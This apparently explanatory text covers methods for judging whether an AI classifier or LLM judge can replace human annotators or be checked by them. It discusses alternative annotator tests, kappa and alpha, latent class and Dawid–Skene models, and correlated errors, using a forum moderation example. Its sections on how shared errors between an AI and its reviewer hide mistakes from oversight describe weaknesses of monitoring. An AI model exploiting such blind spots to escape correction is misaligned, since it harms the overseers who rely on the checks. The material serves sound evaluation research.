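*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test that compares a language model with human annotators to determine whether it can stand in for them. The test needs at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 cases that several of them have labelled.

The test sets aside one reviewer at a time and asks whether the model or that reviewer better matches the others. With three reviewers and a yes/no question, if the two remaining reviewers agree, whoever sides with them does better. If they split, the model and the excluded reviewer tie. The researchers count how often each does at least as well as the other. The model counts as beating that reviewer if a significance test shows that its rate is no more than a set margin below the reviewer's. The model passes overall if it beats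 at least half of the reviewers, after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin according to the cost of human labour, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass while matching the group somewhat less well than the experts it would replace.

The researchers tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, no model passed when comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries, though two passed on the summaries after seeing four worked examples. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

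The test rewards resemblance to the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer. If the majority is wrong about a message, a model that gives the right answer scores lower on that message than one that repeats the mistake. The researchers chose this target because they assumed that no true labels were available. A pass shows that a model can replace a person on the panel without making the panel's answers much less consistent, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is as accurate as the person.

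*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to datasets in which different people labelled different cases. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if the data show that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10 per cent. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed with one standard prompt, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt.

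One dataset, of small photographs of objects and animals, had true labels as well as human ones, so Omar and colleagues could check their test against accuracy. The average annotator was 94 per cent accurate. Eight of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that comparing models with human annotators can track accuracy. But people seldom go wrong when recognising a cat in a photograph, and they probably don't often make the same mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

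A model can also pass against the whole panel but fail to match part of it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### When the human labels are uncertain

A test that uses human agreement as its standard becomes easier to pass as people agree less. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the humans fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

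Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed how a single overall score can hide this effect. In MNLI, one of the datasets they used, five people had labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers compared alpha among these people with alpha between their majority answer and the majority answer from repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet.

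| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between the two majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to match people slightly better than they match each other. Its lead came entirely from items that divided people, and it fell behind on items where they were unanimous.

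The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Selecting unanimous items guarantees an alpha of 1.00 among those five people, and a sixth person would probably not have matched them perfectly either. The model also had an advantage on the divided items, because it was compared with the majority answer, which is steadier than one person's label. Still, the model disagreed with all five people on 11 per cent of the unanimous items. As with the clear-cut chest X-rays, those disagreements are stronger evidence that the AI is wrong than disagreements on divided items, though five people can all be wrong.

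Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that answers at random, and it too looked better as the share of uncertain items grew. Suppose two people answer a yes/no question. When they disagree, any third answer must match one of them, so a coin toss agrees with each person half the time while they never agree with each other. If they split on more than half of the items, the coin agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. Across the 14 replicated studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models agreed less with people where people agreed less with each other, so most models' agreement with people stayed close to the level of agreement among people throughout.

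Two markers can also give marks with the same average and spread while disagreeing about which essays are better. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) imagine five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who awards the same five marks in reverse order matches the average and spread exactly but reverses the ranking. The researchers found a less extreme mismatch with real physics essays. When they gave AI markers sample essays with their marks, the AI's average moved close to the human average, but the AI and human rankings remained almost unrelated. They add that unreliable human marks cannot support strong claims about how well an AI ranks work.

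Kappa can prevent a false conclusion when it is used to check the labels themselves. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), seven raters, some human and some AI, labelled the same 90 items about the fate of scientific questions. Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels on 67 items, for a kappa of 0.60. If the researchers had compared only those two models, as people often do because it takes little effort, the labels would have looked fairly reliable. But kappa between the human raters was only 0.17, despite written decision procedures and worked examples, and no model agreed with a human well enough to count as reliable. The low figures showed that the labelling scheme failed to lead careful readers to the same answer, though not whether the people or the models were reading the items correctly. A mismatch with one person's label was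 therefore poor evidence that the AI had made a mistake.

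## Can error rates be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Unlike agreement statistics, a latent class model includes the right answers in the calculation, as unknowns. It assumes that every case has a true answer and that each rater has a certain sensitivity and specificity. The statistician then looks for the prevalence and error rates that would make the recorded pattern of answers most probable.

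The method developed largely in medicine, where doctors often have to judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the example of computer diagnosis. Like the forum's AI, it looks less accurate than it is when researchers treat the human's answers as correct.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose the forum's AI and its reviewer judge the same 1,000 messages. Both flag 40 messages, only the AI flags 30, only the reviewer flags 10, and neither flags the other 920. The four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three of them are independent. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence of violations, the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

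Very different accounts therefore fit the same log. If the reviewer never errs, there are 50 violations, and the AI has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent. If the AI never errs, there are 70 violations, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 57 per cent and a specificity of 98.9 per cent. Both accounts reproduce all four counts, as do countless others in which both parties make mistakes. More messages in the same proportions would not help to choose between them. In statistical terms, none of the five unknowns is "identified", meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value.

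Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the same count for panels of different sizes.

| Raters | Unknowns | Free numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Each new rater adds two unknowns but doubles the number of possible answer patterns. Three raters are just enough, and a fourth leaves six spare numbers for checking how well the model fits. This count assumes conditional independence, and the estimates can be badly wrong if raters share errors. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) say in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that this assumption is rarely thought valid in clinical practice.

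### A second population

Two raters can be enough to estimate error rates if they judge two populations with different prevalences. Suppose the forum also has a sales board where violations are much more common, and the reviewer flags 500 of 1,000 messages there. If the reviewer is infallible and the AI has the same error rates as on the first board, the AI should flag about 16 messages that the reviewer doesn't, and the reviewer about 100 that the AI doesn't. If instead the AI is infallible and the reviewer has the same error rates as on the first board, those numbers should be about 374 and 1. The sales board's log can therefore rule out at least one of these two accounts, which fitted the first board equally well.

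Hui and Walter turned this idea into a general method. Two raters' results from two populations supply six free numbers. The method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both populations, which leaves six unknowns, namely four error rates and two prevalences. It also assumes that the prevalences differ and that the raters' errors are conditionally independent given the right answer.

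Hui and Walter tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7 per cent of the school district group and 71.7 per cent of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 per cent. In the sanatorium study, separate tests on 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture gave miss rates of 3.0 per cent for the Mantoux test and 3.3 per cent for the Tine test.

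This case was easy because both tests were very accurate and the prevalences were far apart. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests.

The assumption of constant error rates may be harder to defend on a forum. If insults on the sales board are mostly crude and those on the repair board are mostly subtle, the reviewer's sensitivity will differ between the boards. de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019) show one way to check for this in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*. They applied two blood tests to 1,473 cattle from 13 administrative areas, then refitted the model separately at each of their two study sites and got similar estimates. However, few animals had been infected, so even the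 combined data only narrowed one test's sensitivity to between 66 and 99 per cent. With estimates that imprecise, the check would miss a fairly large difference between sites.

### A third rater

Suppose instead that the forum adds a second human reviewer. The calculation is simplest if each rater is equally accurate on violations and harmless messages. Two raters with accuracies a and b then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranging gives:

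2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 measures how far a rater is above chance, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect rater. Suppose the log contains these agreement rates.

| Pair | Agreement | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human 1 | 81.5% | 0.63 |
| AI and human 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Human 1 and human 2 | 71% | 0.42 |

Multiplying the AI's two figures and dividing by the humans' figure cancels both humans' scores and leaves the square of the AI's score. The result is 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81, so the AI's score is 0.9 and its accuracy is 95 per cent. Dividing 0.63 and 0.54 by 0.9 gives scores of 0.7 and 0.6 for the humans, or accuracies of 85 and 80 per cent, so all three accuracies can be calculated without looking up any right answers.

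These accuracies give a probability for each kind of disagreement. The AI is wrong and both humans are right on 3.4 per cent of messages (0.05 × 0.85 × 0.80). The AI is right and both humans are wrong on 2.85 per cent (0.95 × 0.15 × 0.20). When the AI disagrees with both humans, it is therefore wrong only about 54 per cent of the time. When human 1 disagrees with the other two, human 1 is wrong 93 per cent of the time, and for human 2 the figure is 96 per cent. A forum that always sided with the majority would usually be right when it overruled a human, but only slightly more than half the time when it overruled the AI. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate, it would be right in slightly more than half of its disagreements with both humans.

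The 54 per cent is an average over two kinds of disagreement with very different error rates. If the AI flags 14 per cent of all messages, its accuracy implies that 10 per cent are violations. In that case, the AI is wrong 91 per cent of the time when it alone flags a message and 12 per cent of the time when it alone passes one.

The result is also sensitive to sampling error, which in a sample of about 230 messages would typically move the humans' agreement rate by 3 points. If that rate were 68 per cent and the other two stayed the same, the AI's estimated accuracy would be 98.6 per cent, and it would seem to be wrong in only 19 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with both humans. If the rate were 74 per cent, those figures would be 92.1 and 73 per cent. A forum would need far more data before using such estimates to decide whom to believe.

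### What drives the estimates

Most raters are better at recognising one kind of case than the other. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived formulas for three raters whose sensitivity and specificity may differ. They wanted to show practitioners what a computer program does with the raw data when it fits a latent class model.

The formulas use the covariance between two raters, which is the share of cases both flag minus the share both would flag if their answers were unrelated. If errors are conditionally independent, the covariance between raters 1 and 2 is:

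c₁₂ = π(1 − π)J₁J₂

Here π is the prevalence and J is a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a measure known as Youden's J. A rater who flags violations and harmless messages equally often has a J of 0. J does the same job as 2a − 1 in the simpler example, so the same cancellation works. For rater 1, c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ equals π(1 − π)J₁². Pepe and Janes call this quantity C₁ and obtain:

sensitivity = p₁ + √(C₁(1 − π)/π)

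false positive rate = p₁ − √(C₁π/(1 − π))

In these formulas, p₁ is the share of all cases that rater 1 flags. A rater whose answers were unrelated to the truth would flag violations and harmless messages at this same rate. The more strongly rater 1's answers correlate with the other raters' answers, the further apart the estimates of its two rates are, and the more accurate rater 1 appears.

Comparing the association among all three raters with the associations between pairs gives the prevalence of violations. Pepe and Janes write that they have no intuitive explanation for this, but one explanation is that the three-way association measures how lopsided the data are. When violations are rare, the raters together flag a small cluster of cases and pass a large one, so the data are lopsided. When half the cases are violations, the clusters are the same size and the lopsidedness disappears.

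As the formulas show, the method's main weakness is that it attributes every association between raters to the truth. If two human reviewers learned the same mistaken precedent, both would look more accurate than they are. Pepe and Janes had data on 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose true condition was known. The tests tended to err on the same people, and the model estimated sensitivities of 84, 76 and 90 per cent when the true figures were 66, 63 and 75. With three raters, this problem can't be detected from the data, because the model estimates seven quantities from only seven independent numbers, which leaves none to check its fit.

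They also object that accuracy has no clear meaning unless someone has defined the condition the tests should detect. The published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), asks researchers to justify their assumptions with a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. This is a serious problem for the forum's rule against insults, because the "true answer" in the model is whatever the raters' answers have in common, which could be the meaning of the rule or just a habit the raters share.

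### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a procedure that works for larger panels and for more than two possible answers. Its model gives every rater an error table, which lists the probability of each answer for each true category. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which anaesthetists used a standard form to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale.

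If we knew the true answers, we could fill in the error tables by counting. If we knew the error tables and the prevalence, we could work out how probable each true answer is. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's error table.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every case. To do this, multiply the prevalence of that answer by the probability that each rater would respond as they did, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
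4. Recalculate the prevalence and error tables, counting each case in proportion to these probabilities. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

The X-ray data in Walter and Irwig's review can show the effect of one round. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs.

| Readers who reported thickening | Men | Majority vote | Probability of thickening after one round |
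|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | No | Below 0.1% |
| Only A | 23 | No | 10% |
| Only B | 59 | No | 2% |
| Only C | 21 | No | 10% |
| A and B | 12 | Yes | 90% |
| B and C | 11 | Yes | 90% |
| A and C | 19 | Yes | 98% |
| All three | 34 | Yes | Above 99.9% |

By majority vote, 76 men have thickening. Reader B missed 19 of them, or 25 per cent, and raised 59 false alarms among the others. This is a worse record than A's or C's, so the algorithm gives less weight to a report of thickening that only B makes. When only A or only C reports thickening, the algorithm gives the report a 10 per cent chance of being right, even though the majority rejected it. These men now count as partial cases that B missed, which raises B's estimated miss rate to 30 per cent.

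Walter and Irwig report final miss rates of 24, 36 and 25 per cent for A, B and C. Comparing each reader with the majority vote had given lower rates of 14, 25 and 16 per cent, because each reader's own answer helped to decide the majority. But the final estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. Walter and Irwig add that the same data could arise if A and C shared errors, in which case B might not be the worst reader.

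Error tables also need more data as the number of possible answers grows. On a five-point scale, each rater's table has 25 cells. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, applied the Dawid–Skene model to five language models that scored summaries of news articles. On 1,600 summaries, the combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50, the advantage almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.529 and 0.526.

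With little data, the algorithm can also estimate a rater's chance of making a certain kind of mistake as exactly 0. Pullin and colleagues avoid estimates of exactly 0 or 1 by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60 per cent of the time.

How people use the resulting probabilities also matters. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) applies a model of this kind to human ratings of AI systems, but keeps each probability instead of rounding it to the most likely answer. In the three-rater example with 10 per cent prevalence, rounding would classify as harmless every message that only the AI flagged, although about 9 per cent of them are violations.

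### The mirror-image solution

The AI's squared score in that example was 0.81, so the score could be −0.9 as well as 0.9. Taking the negative root gives accuracies of 5, 15 and 20 per cent, which produce the same agreement rates. In general, swapping the names "violation" and "harmless" throughout a latent class model, and adjusting the prevalence and error rates to match, leaves the fit unchanged. Statisticians call this label switching, and more data cannot resolve it.

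The usual remedy is to assume that the raters beat chance, meaning that J is above zero. Hui and Walter defend this assumption for the established test by arguing that a test that did not beat chance would have no practical value. Even a reviewer who catches only 40 per cent of violations beats chance if they flag fewer than 40 per cent of harmless messages.

Majority voting can pass a message that is probably a violation. Suppose half of a batch of messages are violations, and three reviewers, whose errors are independent, each catch 40 per cent of violations and flag 5 per cent of harmless messages. A message flagged by exactly one reviewer has a 76 per cent chance of being a violation, but the majority vote would pass it.

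However, raters can do worse than chance on questions that mislead most people. If the forum fitted a model only to such messages, the model would swap the right and wrong answers, and the AI that avoided the common mistake would appear to be the least accurate rater.

### Asking the same AI again

A forum that cannot afford a third rater might instead run its AI several times on each message. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested how useful such repeated answers are in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Seven openly available language models judged whether proposed answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer, for a total of 52,500 judgements. They compared the results with labels from at least two human annotators, with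 a third settling disagreements.

The models mostly repeated their answers when given the same item again. If the correlation between two answers to the same item is ρ, then N answers carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, ρ was 0.72 with the standard prompt, so ten answers were equivalent to 1.34 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.39. On the 150 items where correct and incorrect answers were about equally common, ten answers were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones for every model and prompt.

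A standard latent class model treats the ten answers as independent, so it counts a model's consistency as accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted one for each of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 0.31. Its 95 per cent intervals for the rate at which models accepted wrong answers never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

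Their alternative, a beta-binomial latent class model, allows for items that a model consistently gets wrong. Each item has its own probability of receiving a "yes", which varies around the average for correct or incorrect answers according to a beta distribution. One extra unknown, ρ, describes how strongly the verdicts on an item cluster. The researchers prove that five verdicts per item are enough to identify the unknowns in almost all cases, but four may not be. With four, for example, a judge that accepts 15 per cent of wrong answers when half of all answers are correct can produce exactly the same data as one that accepts 38 per cent of wrong answers when a quarter are correct.

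On the balanced items, the new model's intervals contained the human-label value for wrongly accepted answers in 90 per cent of settings. But they were 0.53 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they often did little to narrow down the error rate. In simulations where ρ was 0.9 and the two error rates added up to 0.25, the model still underestimated that sum by about 0.19 with ten answers per item. All the answers come from one source, so the model has to rely on the assumed shape of the beta distribution to separate the two classes. A second rater with different weaknesses would provide better evidence.

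The results also depended heavily on J. When J was above 0.8, the beta-binomial model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96 per cent of the time. When J was below 0.2, the model did no better than chance, and in the seven settings where J was zero or negative, it tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

Zhang and Martinez then found that, for judges with a J of about 0.16, revealing the human labels for five to seven items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 0.29 to 0.03. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because they chose items whose share of correct answers was close to that of the whole set. The labels did not make the model any better at telling which of the remaining answers were correct. A forum with a weak AI could therefore use a few verified messages to estimate roughly how common violations are, but it would still have no good way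 to decide who is right about the next disputed message.

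## What if the overseer and the AI make the same mistakes?

If the AI and the reviewer both pass a message that breaks the policy, the log records agreement and nobody has a reason to recheck it. Suppose the AI is wrong on 3 per cent of yes/no cases and the reviewer on 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.3 per cent of cases (0.03 × 0.10). The table compares this with a forum where both are wrong on 2 per cent of cases.

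| | Independent errors | 2% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI wrong | 2.7% | 1% |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 9.7% | 8% |
| Disagreement rate | 12.4% | 9% |
| Probability that the AI is wrong, given disagreement | 22% | 11% |
| Share of the AI's errors on which the reviewer agrees with it | 10% | 67% |
| Probability that both are wrong, given agreement | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The reviewer and the AI are each as accurate in the second column as in the first, but they disagree more than a quarter less often. A forum that tracked only its disagreement rate could mistake this for progress. Shared errors remove the same number of cases from the disagreements where the reviewer is wrong as from those where the AI is wrong. This barely reduces the first group, which is large, but removes most of the second, which is small, so a disagreement becomes weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. If the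 AI were the less accurate of the two, shared errors would make a disagreement stronger evidence against it.

The AI gets 3 per cent of messages wrong, and investigating every disagreement would uncover only a third of those mistakes. If the forum corrected them, the AI would reach 98 per cent accuracy, and the reviewer would share all of its remaining mistakes. To find those, someone has to check messages on which the AI and the reviewer agreed. About 1 in 45 of these is wrong, so a check of 100 would find no errors about 11 per cent of the time.

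This much overlap is realistic. When Shi and colleagues compared lay raters with Sonnet 4.6, both were wrong on 22 per cent of questions, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The raters also got 63 per cent of the questions that the model missed wrong, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

### Why errors coincide

Two reviewers can make the same mistakes without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of a forum's violations are crude insults and half are subtle ones, and each reviewer independently catches 95 per cent of the crude ones and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. Each reviewer then misses 37.5 per cent of all violations. If all violations were equally hard to catch, about 14 per cent would get past both reviewers. Instead, about 25 per cent do, because most of the violations each reviewer misses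 are subtle insults.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, describe this problem in medical testing. Severe infections are easier for every test to detect, so different tests tend to miss the same mild ones. Uninfected people may also carry other parasites that cause false positives on several tests at once. Similarly, both an AI and its overseer could wrongly flag friendly banter on a forum if it looks like abuse to anyone who reads only one message.

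Training can pass mistakes from people to an AI. A classifier that learns the forum's rules from labelled examples also learns the labellers' habits. If they always allow insults phrased as questions, the AI will learn to allow them too, and a reviewer from the same team will agree. A model that reads the written policy is less likely to learn such habits, but its developers have usually still trained it to give answers that people rate highly.

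When the overseer is another AI model, the two have even more in common. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) list shared training texts, benchmarks, synthetic data, alignment procedures and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They therefore make no assumption about how different models' errors are related. Seeing each other's answers is another cause of shared mistakes, which a later section covers.

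Shared difficulty is the easier problem to handle. If the forum can tell crude insults from subtle ones, it can estimate error rates for each type separately, and in this example the reviewers' errors are independent within each type. Sorting by difficulty doesn't help when one rater has learned a mistake from another, because such mistakes can occur on easy cases too.

### Three raters, two of whom share errors

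The previous section calculated the accuracies of an AI and two human reviewers (95, 85 and 80 per cent) from their agreement rates alone, assuming that their errors were independent. Now suppose that the two humans trained together and picked up the same habits. Each is as accurate as before, but both are now wrong on 7.5 per cent of messages instead of 3 per cent. This raises their agreement with each other from 71 to 80 per cent. The AI's errors are still independent of theirs, so it agrees with them as often as before, on 81.5 and 77 per cent of messages.

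The AI's squared score was 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81. The 0.42 now becomes 0.60 (2 × 0.80 − 1), which lowers the squared score to 0.567. The AI's score therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.753, and its estimated accuracy falls to 88 per cent. Dividing 0.63 and 0.54 by 0.753 gives the humans' new scores.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate when the humans share errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 88% |
| Human 1 | 85% | 92% |
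| Human 2 | 80% | 86% |

The AI is the most accurate of the three by a wide margin, but the method now ranks it below human 1. When the AI disagrees with both humans, these estimates imply that it is wrong 91 per cent of the time, but it is actually wrong 34 per cent of the time. A forum that trusted the estimates would side with the humans and be wrong in about two thirds of these cases. With only three raters, the forum could not detect this error from the log.

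The method gives higher accuracy estimates to raters who share errors. Suppose instead that the humans are independent again, but the AI learned from human 1's labels and copied some of the mistakes, so that both are wrong on 3 per cent of messages. They then agree on 86 per cent, and the AI's estimated accuracy rises to 98 per cent. The estimate for human 2, who did not copy anyone's mistakes, falls from 80 to 78 per cent.

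The same thing happened with the three hearing tests whose sensitivities the model overestimated. When Pepe and Janes also used the model to classify the 666 people, it gave anyone with at least two positive tests a probability of hearing impairment of 78 per cent or more, which suggests a simple majority rule. That rule classified 42 per cent of the unimpaired people as impaired and missed 30 per cent of the impaired. They conclude in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails.

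### What the latent class measures

A latent class model sorts cases into two groups based on whatever the raters' answers have in common, so the groups may not match "violation" and "harmless". *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) therefore separates the latent class from the true class and examines how much error rates can differ depending on which one they are measured against.

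Suppose every rater on the forum reacts to a rude tone rather than to what the policy forbids. One reviewer flags 90 per cent of rude messages and 5 per cent of polite ones, and 10 per cent of harmless messages are rude. The model will separate the messages into rude and polite groups and estimate the reviewer's false alarm rate at 5 per cent. The true rate is 13.5 per cent, the weighted average over polite and rude harmless messages (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90).

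Spencer builds on a proof by Uebersax (1988) that the model's error rates are either too low or correct if two conditions hold. Raters must flag cases in the positive latent class at least as often as cases in the negative one, and within each latent class, their answers must not depend on the truth. Each true error rate is then an average of a low rate and a high one, while the model's estimate is only the low one.

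A survey that Spencer discusses shows how large the difference can be. Researchers asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about bad grades, and compared the answers with the university's records. The model estimated that the questions missed 2, 45 and 1 per cent of the people who had received a D or an F, but the records showed that they missed 26, 59 and 25 per cent. People who hide or forget a bad grade probably do so whatever the wording, and the model would count them as never having had one. It still identified the second question as by far the worst, so a model can rank raters correctly even when its estimates of their error rates are badly wrong.

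In criminal trials, people may not even agree on what makes a verdict correct. Spencer reports a model of 271 trials in four American jurisdictions. In each trial, the judge recorded the verdict he or she would have given, and both judge and jury rated the strength of the evidence. Among defendants in the latent "not guilty" class, juries convicted 25 per cent, and judges would have convicted 37 per cent. But "not guilty" could mean that the defendant did not commit the crime, or that the prosecution failed to prove it. A defendant who committed the crime but faced weak evidence is "not guilty" only in the second sense. Judge and jury also hear the same evidence, so if it misleads both, their agreement will look like accuracy.

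Because this model also uses the ratings of evidence, Uebersax's guarantee no longer applies directly. Spencer derives a limit on how much the estimates could overstate the true error rates. For juries the limit is 0.3 percentage points, so their rate of wrongful conviction should be about 25 per cent or higher on either definition of guilt. For judges the limit is 18 points, so their true rate could be as low as 19 per cent. These figures ignore sampling error, and the trials were not a random sample.

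A model can also go wrong by having too few classes. In the forum example, suppose crude and subtle insults each make up 10 per cent of messages. Each of three reviewers independently catches 95 per cent of the crude insults and 30 per cent of the subtle ones, and flags 2 per cent of harmless messages. The data contain three kinds of message, but the standard model allows only two classes.

| | Truth | Two-class estimate |
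|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of violations | 20% | 12% |
| Each reviewer's sensitivity | 62.5% | 90% |
| Each reviewer's specificity | 98% | 96% |

The model has put most of the subtle insults in the same class as the harmless messages. The reviewers look excellent because the violations they usually miss no longer count as violations. With three raters, the model fits these data perfectly.

### Whether the data can expose the problem

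With four or more raters, a bad fit to the standard model could reveal shared errors, and statisticians can then use a model that allows them. But *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that with only a few tests, models with different assumptions about shared errors may fit the data about equally well. Choosing the wrong model can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

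For example, Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, on 320 feverish patients in Thailand. Four were blood tests that might share errors. When the model allowed shared errors only among infected patients, it estimated that growing the bacteria in a laboratory detected 60 per cent of infections. The estimate was 74 per cent when the model allowed shared errors only among uninfected patients, and 67 per cent when it allowed them in both groups. The last version predicted the data best, but the other two did almost as well.

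Formal checks of fit are not much help. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, found in simulations that these checks often miss shared errors at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined whether the checks can at least show which raters share errors. They simulated four diagnostic tests, only the first two of which shared errors, under 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, sample size and strength of dependence.

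The most common check, which compares the observed correlation of each pair of tests with the fitted one, identified the two tests that shared errors only 12 per cent of the time. It picked the third and fourth tests instead 65 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that the model builds its latent class around the two tests that share errors, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. On a forum, two reviewers with the same bad habit could therefore make it look as though the AI and an independent expert shared errors. Across all the settings, the model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the linked tests by 9 percentage points, and in the worst few per cent of cases by 40 or more.

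Even so, a latent class model that wrongly assumes errors are independent can be better than treating the overseer as infallible. Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 people taking five tests, four of which shared errors among infected people. When the model wrongly assumed independence, its 95 per cent intervals for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value only 8 per cent of the time. Treating the fifth test as perfect was worse. It made the other four tests' specificities look 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and their 95 per cent intervals never contained the true values.

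That comparison somewhat favours latent class models, because the simulated reference test missed about a third of infections. A forum would lose less by trusting a nearly perfect reviewer. But the latent class model also does better in the three-rater example. If the forum took human 1's answers as the truth, it would put the AI's accuracy at 81.5 per cent, further below the true 95 per cent than the latent class estimate of 88.

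Uncertainty about shared errors can affect even an estimate of how often an AI and a person agree, which doesn't require knowing who is right. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) estimated how often an AI that detects cell nuclei would agree with a new qualified reader, using five readers' answers on 1,144 possible nuclei. Raw agreement was 55 per cent both when the readers saw suggestions from a different AI and when they didn't. The estimate for a new reader ranged from about 41 to 65 per cent, depending on assumptions about the structure of the data, including how the AI's answers were related to the readers'.

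The difference between the two conditions stayed close to zero under most of these assumptions. Similarly, a forum might learn more reliably whether a change in procedure affected agreement than how much agreement there is. However, in simulated data, even this comparison became unreliable when AI answers were related to human answers differently in the two conditions. The nuclei also came from only five patients.

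### Errors that AI models share

An organisation that distrusts a single AI overseer may use a panel of models from different companies and count their votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

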